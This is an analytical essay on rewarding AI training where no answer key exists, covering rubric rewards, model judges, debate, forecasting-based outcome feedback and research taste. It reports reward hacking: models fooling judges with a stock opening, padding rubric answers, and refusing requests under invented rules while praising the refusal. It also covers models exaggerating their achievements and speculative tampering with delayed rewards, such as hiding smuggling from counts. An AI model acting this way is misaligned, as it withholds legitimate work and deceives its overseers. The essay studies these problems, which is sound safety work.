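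The open-ended tests also measure approval. A model trained to please one judge has an advantage when another judge with similar tastes compares its answers with a rival's. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain chat training's lead on Arena-Hard, which was still 77.0 to 62.8 after adjusting for both. Subtler ways of pleasing a judge could still contribute. The experiment had no independent measure of usefulness, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from more useful answers and how much from rater exploitation.

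A supporter of Amodei could say that small models trained for a few hours are still at the GPT-1 stage, and that large developers train on a far wider range of tasks. That may be true, but those developers haven't published comparable experiments. The results also give any developer a practical reason to keep approval as part of training. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, higher on both than models given either kind of training alone.

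None of these experiments tests transfer to work on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends. Researchers could train models on different proxies, ask them to continue the projects from an early stage, and compare their judgments with what the original teams found. Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that experts can judge well and non-experts can't, using the experts' verdicts as the answer key. Good results would make transfer to harder work more believable, but researchers would still have to assume that it extends to questions that experts get wrong.

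## Rewards for work without an answer key

If skill carries over only partly from checkable tasks, developers need a reward for the open-ended work itself. The critics' second premise is that substitute rewards won't make up for the missing skill either. Developers have several substitutes, but all of them still depend on some human judgment, for example in writing a reference answer or a list of criteria. Some substitutes are easier to protect from exploitation than others.

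### Comparing an answer with a reference

The method closest to automatic checking still uses a known answer but doesn't require an exact match. Suppose the reference answer to a history question is "the harvest failed and grain prices doubled". A rule that searches for those words would reject nearly every correct answer. A generative verifier is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the new answer, then judges whether the two answers agree. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a model on rewards that reflect the verifier's confidence, so an answer might earn 0.8 rather than just 0 or 1. The model and its verifier each had 7 billion parameters, but the model beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, by 8.6%.

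*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* describes another method, which uses no verifier. The model learns to produce reasoning that makes a known solution more probable as the next thing it writes. Developers can then train on long proofs that no rule could match against an answer key. But both methods require that someone has already answered the question, and a minister who asks for a new strategy has no reference answer to compare it with.

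A model can exploit a judge even when the judge has a reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had learned to write only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", and the judge consistently rewarded it. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and majority voting didn't reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped a good deal. Anyone who reads the answers can see what has gone wrong, as they can when a model exploits a faulty software test.

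### Telling human work from a model's

*Right in the Right Way* combines a verifiable reward with examples of human work. One model writes answers while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from answers that people wrote. The first model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer that the discriminator classifies as human. The two train together, so the discriminator can learn to recognise new signs that an answer came from the first model as they appear.

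In bug fixing, this method matched the success rate of training on the verifiable reward alone, and the model's changes were much closer to the ones human programmers had made. That could address some of the complaints about code quality in METR's study. People still have to choose the human examples, even though they don't rate the model's output, and the reward measures only how closely the output resembles those examples. A policy memo could therefore pass as human while repeating every common mistake of its genre, and one better than any of the examples might not pass.

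### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics go further, because they can score an answer that looks nothing like a reference. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a method that many others have since built on. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers chose the weights for these labels by hand: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model, the judge, marks each criterion 1 if an answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

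r(x, y) = [w₁c₁(x, y) + … + w_k c_k(x, y)] / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, k the number of criteria, w the weight of each criterion and c the judge's mark. With a single criterion, such as matching an answer key, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The answer should say that a baby under three months needs urgent care (essential), explain how to take a temperature (important), mention fluids (optional) and avoid recommending aspirin (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that only gives the urgent warning and avoids aspirin scores 1.9/2.9, or 66%. An answer that leaves out the warning but meets the other three criteria also scores 66%.

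Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. Compared with training on scores from a judge without a rubric, this method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 30 to about 39. The model that supplied the training rewards also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from learning what that model tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, which makes its smaller gain more convincing.

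A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps show where the improvement comes from.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge scores the answer directly | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

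A checklist helped even when no person had contributed to it, and a model that had seen a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. So most of the human judgment in this method is in the reference answers and the weights the researchers chose. The criteria are written before the answers they will score, as with a formal specification, so an answer's polish can't influence them.

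### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested what happens when a model trains hard on such a reward. The team included Gunjal and two of the other original researchers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models from different companies mark the same answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the model had just begun to satisfy, according to the training judge, and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

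A stronger judge therefore solved much of the first problem, but the rubric was a second one. When the outside judges used the rubric to compare medical answers, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out.

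*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria into a single score. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. Its score on the detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, written by clinicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

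The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, and added conditions that would cancel the credit. This raised the model's score on the clinicians' criteria to 36.8 without reducing its score on the detailed ones, but 36.8 was still well below its starting score.

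The outside judges in both experiments were models, and no clinician read the answers, though Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Part of the original model's high score in the second experiment came from cautious answers that met few of the detailed requirements. Rubrics don't always cause this harm. In the same study, judges that weren't given a rubric preferred the trained models' creative writing and dialogue.

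Researchers usually detect exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that this comparison would have missed. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to earn high scores from a small judge that reasoned before scoring. A much larger judge also gave the trained model very high scores. On a public test of creative writing, a third judge preferred its answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had learned to refuse requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal.

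Different judge models can share a weakness. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give high marks to answers with empty assurances and generic safety advice but none of the required content. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), trained models pick up their judge's systematic errors more than its random ones. If a judge wrongly marks down a certain kind of correct answer, the model learns to decline questions that call for it. Using several judges doesn't help if they all make the same error.

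### What human readers preferred

The best evidence for rubrics comes from experiments in which people judged the results. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had models extract research goals and rubrics from thousands of published papers. They then trained a model to write research plans for those goals, using a frozen copy of the original model to grade the plans against rubrics that the model in training couldn't see. They also set a strict length limit, because plans had grown much longer in early trials. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans, preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals, and approved 84% of the rubric criteria.

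Two smaller comparisons had similar results. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of the human readers, none of them experts, preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original model's in 8.7%. A majority of model judges chose the trained model's answer in 63.3% of cases. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports that people who compared 30 pairs of research reports preferred those from a rubric-trained model, especially for their factual support.

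These results rule out the claim that rubric training only fools models. They don't show that the plans would have worked, because nobody carried them out. The experts read carefully, so their approval is much better than a hurried labeller's, but an approved plan could still have a flaw that experts tend to miss.

### Critique and decomposition

Researchers can also keep a person as the judge and use AI to make the judging easier. These methods are called scalable oversight. The simplest is critique, which puts Christiano's suggestion into practice. One model reports flaws in another's work, and a person only has to confirm them. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, described an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when a model gave them critiques.

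Leike also described a way to test such methods on work that has no answer key, and credited the idea to another researcher. Researchers take a real answer and insert a subtle flaw. They then give each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, with or without an AI assistant, and measure how often evaluators find the flaw. The researchers need to know only that the altered version is worse, not whether the original was perfect. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of real flaws.

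Decomposition extends the same idea to harder tasks. Leike's first level consists of tasks that people can judge reliably by themselves, such as deciding whether a reported bug is real. Developers train an assistant only on those tasks. The second level consists of tasks that people can judge reliably with this assistant's help, such as deciding whether a large program is free of serious bugs. Assistants trained at the second level then help people judge a third. Leike warned that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust an assistant. A model might detect that a task was too hard for its supervisors to judge and disregard what they wanted.

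### Settling a debate by checking one form

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers, and each is rewarded for convincing a judge. Each model therefore has an incentive to look for the most damaging flaw in the other's argument.

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many advanced chips entered the country in 1,024 shipments, each with its own customs form. The true total is 512,000. Debater A claims it is 513,000, and debater B disputes this. The judge doesn't have time to read all the forms.

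A must first state a total for each half of the shipments, and the two must add up to 513,000. At least one is false. Say A gives 256,000 for the first half, which is true, and 257,000 for the second, which is 1,000 too high. B challenges the second half, so A must divide it into two groups of 256 and give a total for each. Again at least one is false, and B challenges a false one. After ten divisions only one shipment is left. A claims it contained 1,500 chips. The judge reads the form for that shipment, sees 500, and rules against A.

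If A had told the truth from the start, any group B challenged would have led to a form that proved A right. Honesty is therefore the winning strategy for both sides, and the judge needs to read only one of the 1,024 forms to settle the dispute.

The example works because a false total must have a false part, B can tell which part it is, and the judge can check the last piece. A real argument may lack any of these. Every sentence in a policy memo can be true while the memo leaves out the consideration that matters most. Some claims rest on many pieces of evidence that aren't independent, which is an especially serious problem in safety assessments. A long argument can also contain an error that the opposing debater suspects but can't locate.

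### Debates with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison that stood in for ordinary human feedback, a single model argued for an assigned answer, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

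This supports using debate rather than a single persuasive adviser, but the judges still made many mistakes, and a coin toss would have been right half the time. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller benefit in an earlier experiment, where debates about COVID-19 raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites experiments in which judges agreed more often with more capable single advisers and became less accurate as a result.

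Debaters can exploit judges too. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one model judge, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect, although training would also select for the tricks that work.

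### Debates with weaker models as judges

People can't judge the millions of answers a model produces in training, so most practical versions of debate use a weaker model as the judge. The results are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, a stronger model proposed an answer and criticised it, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was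 better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on a judge.

These experiments test finished models, but models learn to exploit their raters during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on training so far. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the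 judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model kept most of what it had learned.

The gain in peak accuracy was small, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. In early trials, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but kept the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such limits probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

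### What becomes of approval

Generative verifiers come closest to replacing human approval, but only where someone already has a good answer. Critique and debate still rely on approval and can make it more accurate, provided the judge checks what the critic says. Rubrics replace part of it by breaking a vague overall impression into specific questions, many of which have factual answers. They also hide some judgments that a direct rating would leave visible. A medical answer's score of 66% doesn't show that someone decided an urgent warning should count for as much as temperature advice and a reminder about fluids. But anyone can inspect and correct a rubric, which is harder to do with a labeller's taste.

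Defenders of scalable oversight can accept that rewards still depend on a judge's approval. They argue that the judge doesn't have to match the model on the whole task, only to judge each small step well enough that a false claim loses. The customs example supports this argument. A judge who misreads 1% of forms would make about ten mistakes in reading all 1,024, and any of them could make the total wrong. In the debate, the same judge has to read only one form correctly.

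But A chooses where to put the false number. If the judge misreads forms at random, the choice helps A little, because the judge will still catch the lie 99% of the time. If the judge always misreads a certain clerk's handwriting, and that clerk filled in ten of the forms, A can put the lie in one of those and win every time. Training rewards A for finding forms the judge misreads, so 99% average accuracy isn't enough for a judge, just as it isn't for a test suite.

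Small steps make this weakness easier to find and repair. B can explain the handwriting to the judge, and researchers can plant errors in forms to find out which ones the judge misses. Neither remedy is available when the judge must assess a long memo as a whole and nobody knows its real faults. The defenders' reply is therefore strong for work that people can divide into pieces with clear answers, but weaker for the work in the critics' third premise. Leike himself said that the higher levels of his scheme are hard to judge well. He gave one of the critics' examples, saying he didn't know whether people had a good system for figuring out which economic policies are good.

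## Strategy and policy advice, where outcomes come late

Nobody can judge an economic policy well on the day it is proposed, but its effects eventually appear. Optimists can therefore argue that much strategic advice can be checked eventually. A memo on chip exports, for example, contains predictions about how other governments will react, and many of those will have come true or failed within a year. A developer could wait for the results and reward the model for the predictions it got right. The main advantage of this method, called outcome feedback, is that good writing doesn't make a forecast more likely to come true.

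### Training on forecasts

The reward usually comes from the Brier score. If a model gives an event probability p, its penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the event's true chance is q. The average penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the model does best by reporting p = q. For an event with a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. The honest forecast therefore earns a higher reward on average, even though a labeller might prefer the confident one.

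In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 more generated by software. On 1,265 later questions, the trained model's combined forecasts had an average penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Answering 50% every time would give a penalty of 0.25. The market's prices had the lowest penalty, at 0.151.

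The training went wrong easily. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek's algorithm does, made rare but serious mistakes count too little. The model became overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, but some answers then became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both.

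Waiting for events would make training very slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, avoided the wait by training a model on events that had already happened, but after its knowledge cutoff. One language model turned about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another discarded faulty questions and removed hints about the answers, which left about 52,000. Training on questions that still contained the hints made the model a worse forecaster. With the hints removed, a model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial ones. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, report a 27% better Brier score from similar training, which uses the outcomes of events as labels.

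In most of this work, researchers give the model its evidence, whereas a policy adviser has to find out what matters. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do its own research. The model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, each time searching a news archive that stopped at that date. On a test with several possible outcomes per question, where assigning equal probabilities would give a penalty of 0.771, the model's penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626. It improved both by finding better evidence and by drawing better probabilities from it.

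### Scores against people

Metaculus, a company that runs forecasting tournaments, has repeatedly matched a team of the best AI bots against a team of professional forecasters on questions whose answers were not yet known. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, gives the results up to mid-2025, and the company has since published the spring 2026 results. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

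| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The last result, from 99 questions, is too close to call. But nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

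In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions also come with a market price, which a system could simply copy. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that by August no entrant had clearly beaten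 the price it was shown, and neither had the superforecasters.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. One tournament leaves a lot of room for luck, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. But together with the other results, the win is strong evidence that AI can forecast events a few months away about as well as skilled people.

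The tournaments are weaker evidence for outcome feedback as a training method. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the most successful systems had combined general-purpose models with software for gathering evidence, apparently without special training in forecasting. Mantic, a forecasting company, then trained an open model on about 10,000 resolved questions. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The training brought it level with the best general-purpose models, which had scored well above it beforehand.

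### From a forecast to a recommendation

Governments already buy such forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies an American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry. But a minister who asks for advice wants to know what each option would lead to, and because she will choose only one, the forecasts for the others can't be checked against outcomes.

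As a result, part of the advice can't be scored. If a model predicts that tighter export controls would cost 10,000 jobs and that keeping the present rules would lead to disaster, and the minister tightens the controls, nobody will learn whether the second prediction was right. The model could have exaggerated the disaster to get its recommendation accepted, and outcome feedback would never penalise it. If the government sometimes picked an option at random, any of the predictions might be tested, so exaggerating would risk a penalty, but few ministers would choose security policy that way.

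A model can accurately forecast what will follow the chosen option without being able to predict what difference that option makes. Suppose governments tend to tighten controls when a rival's chip industry is advancing quickly. Tight controls will then often precede rapid progress, and a model can score well by predicting this pattern even if it can't predict whether the controls will slow that progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if the government does this, what will happen?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected the systems to improve gradually. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test causal forecasts because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare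 the outcomes. They can't do this in the real world, which is much more complex than the game.

Luck affects policy as it does trading, but policy has far fewer comparable cases to average it out. If one adviser's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%, each would have to advise on about 200 independent decisions for that ten-point difference to equal two standard errors. No country has made 200 comparable decisions about chip exports, whereas a forecasting company can find thousands of questions about elections and oil prices.

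Old cases can't easily supply enough training examples. Chandak and colleagues could train on past events because their model didn't know the results. To train in the same way on the five-year effects of a policy, a developer would need a model whose knowledge stopped at least five years ago. Telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well, according to an experiment described in *AI forecasting in 2026*. Models pretending not to know the results did much better than models that really didn't know them.

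Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. If an adviser warns that smuggling will double and the government responds by hiring more inspectors, smuggling may stay flat. The warning was useful, but a scoring rule would count it as a mistake. A forecast that a rival will retaliate can make itself come true by leading the government to act in ways that provoke retaliation. Training a model only for accuracy would reward the second kind of prediction over the first.

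### When experience teaches people to judge

Where outcomes can't supply the reward, people have to judge the advice. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions quickly, tried to settle their disagreement about when to trust expert judgment in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the experts must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A fire captain, for example, learns within minutes whether he has misread a burning building. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasting failed the first condition almost completely.

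Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) had already provided evidence for that pessimism. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly better than well-read outsiders. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and those most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate. When their forecasts failed, many said they had nearly been right or had only got the timing wrong.

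These findings are a reason not to use approval to train models for policy advice. If the experts whom audiences sought out were less accurate, a model trained to win over a similar audience could learn to give less accurate advice. An expert who grades a memo five years later may also make the same excuses for a failed prediction she had agreed with.

Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments with precise questions and regular scoring, some people did consistently well. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So politics is predictable enough for skill to matter over months, though perhaps not over decades. Subject knowledge seems to help less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term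 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions on topics such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons.

An AI system can get far more practice than any person. Chandak and colleagues' model could learn from more scored questions in one training run than most analysts see in a career, which largely meets Kahneman and Klein's second condition. But training can't make an irregular environment regular. It also doesn't give the minister more experience, and she may see the results of only a handful of comparable decisions while in office.

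Ryan Greenblatt treats this as a problem for any plan to hand AI systems the job of managing AI risk. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* lists making good strategic decisions in areas with poor feedback among the abilities such systems would need. Greenblatt suggests that people could keep making the strategic choices until later systems can be trusted with them. That may be safer, but it relies on people whose strategic judgment has also had little feedback.

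### Whether to tighten chip export controls

Suppose a government already bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to a rival and asks an AI system whether to extend the ban to slightly slower chips. The system recommends extending it, and its memo might rest on the following claims.

| Claim in the memo | When anyone will know |
|---|---|
| At least two allies will adopt the same limits | Within a year |
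| The rival will restrict exports of a mineral that chipmakers need | Within a year |
| The largest exporter's sales to the rival will fall by half | Within a year |
| The rival won't mass-produce an equivalent chip before 2031 | In about five years |
| Smugglers will bring in fewer than 50,000 chips a year | Never exactly, since successful smugglers don't report their sales |
| Without the extension, the rival's AI industry would be a year further ahead | Never |
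| The extension won't push the rival into building a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had | Never |
| A year's delay in the rival's military AI is worth $12 billion in lost trade | Value judgment |
| A slightly higher risk of armed conflict is an acceptable price | Value judgment |

A developer could train on the first three claims now, and a model might become very good at them. They don't settle the recommendation. Leaving aside the risk of conflict, the memo's argument comes down to

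net benefit = v × D − C

where C is the cost in lost trade, D is the number of months by which the extension delays the rival, and v is what one month of delay is worth. Say that everyone agrees on a cost of $8 billion and a value of $1 billion a month. If the delay is twelve months, the extension is worth $4 billion. If it is six months, it loses $2 billion. The delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so no later event will reveal which figure was right. Someone who valued a month at only $500 million would reject the extension in both cases.

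Defenders of outcome feedback can reasonably reply that researchers can estimate D by comparing the rival with a similar country that faced no ban, or by looking at what happened after earlier restrictions. A minister can also give more weight to an adviser with a good record on the claims that did resolve, as she would with a human adviser. Both would improve on choosing the memo that reads best. But a good record on sales figures helps only if it carries over to the effects of a ban, which is the problem of transfer again. The value of delaying a rival also depends on how fast AI advances, which forecasters have predicted badly. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result soon afterwards.

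Mixed training could also teach a model which claims it can exaggerate without penalty. If outcomes determine the reward for the first three claims and readers' approval determines the rest, training rewards the model for being careful about sales and persuasive about the delay. The critics' second premise is therefore too strong for many of the predictions in a policy memo, where outcome feedback works well, but it holds for the claims this recommendation depends on.

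### Tampering with a delayed reward

Outcome feedback seems incomplete, and Greenblatt warns that it could also be dangerous. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which often exaggerated what they had achieved on difficult tasks and left out problems. He thinks the main cause is training that rewarded work for looking successful. A natural remedy is to delay the reward until the truth has had time to come out, but he worries that models might then learn "long-lasting tampering to game longer-run retrospectively determined rewards".

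In the chip example, suppose the same AI system that recommended the extension also helps customs officials detect smuggling. If the reward arrives the day after the memo, the system gains by making the memo look good. If the reward arrives after three years and depends on the official count of smuggled chips, the system can earn it by giving good advice, or by classifying suspicious shipments as harmless to keep the count low. A crude trick that an auditor finds in the second year earns nothing, so training favours tricks that stay hidden until the reward arrives. The longer the delay, the more the system gains from influence over the records and over anyone who might correct them. Greenblatt argues that sufficiently capable systems with such motives could eventually try to take power, because that would be the most reliable way to secure the result.

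Greenblatt makes this argument about future systems, with many caveats. He doesn't think current models have a coherent plan of this kind, and attributes their behaviour mostly to habits that training reinforced. He gave about a 70% chance that the particular problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, though he expected similar ones to persist on tasks that are very hard to check. The danger from outcome feedback arises when developers train a system on the results of its own actions. A model that forecasts events from an old news archive can't affect the outcomes, because they were fixed before it saw the questions.

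One way to limit tampering is to train on past events and on decisions in which the system had no part. Where that isn't possible, the government can specify in advance which figures will count and have them collected by an agency that neither uses the system nor takes its advice. In the chip case, inspectors could open a random sample of shipments that the system had cleared. Comparing the customs figures with independent evidence, such as black-market prices, would force a cheating system to corrupt several sources at once. Shorter delays also reduce the gain from lasting tampering, but they bring back the reward for work that merely looks good. Feedback from safely closed cases is also less direct than feedback from real decisions.

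Greenblatt doubts two other remedies. Developers could train AI systems to report one another's misconduct, but they could receive many reports and still not know how to fix the cause. They could also use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, so that it doesn't learn cheating as a general habit. This works less well with real decisions, because the model will have acted without that instruction and nobody can go back three years and rerun the policy with it.

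Independent inspectors can protect the count of smuggled chips, but they can't directly measure whether the policy delayed the rival by a year, as promised in the memo. An official who reviews the policy in 2031 will have to estimate what the rival would have achieved without it, perhaps with help from a newer and more persuasive AI system.

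## Research direction and scientific taste

A research laboratory has an advantage over a ministry because it can often test its options. If two training methods look promising, researchers can try both and keep the better one. But experiments take time and computing power, and most laboratories have more ideas than they can test. Research taste is skill in judging, before results are in, which questions, experiments and directions are worth pursuing. The critics' third premise includes research direction because they expect people to keep making these choices by judgment, and to judge AI systems' proposals the same way.

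### Four skills

Research taste combines generating ideas, predicting which will work, choosing among them under a budget, and knowing when to stop. Prediction is the easiest to score, because someone can write down a forecast, run the experiment and compare the two. Until somebody tries an idea, people can only rate how good it looks. Choices are harder still to score, because the rejected projects never produce results. Decisions to stop are hard to score for a similar reason, since nobody learns whether an abandoned project would have worked with another month.

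These skills also depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory can pursue modest ideas, which take a week each and have a 60% chance of improving a model by 2 points, or ambitious ones, which take four weeks each and have a 10% chance of improving it by 30 points. On average, the modest ideas gain 1.2 points a week and the ambitious ones 0.75. A researcher who can tell after one week whether an ambitious idea is failing would drop nine out of ten at that point. Her ambitious ideas would then take 1.3 weeks on average and gain about 2.3 points a week. They are therefore the better choice for her, but not for a colleague who predicts results equally well and never gives up early.

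### Ideas before and after the experiment

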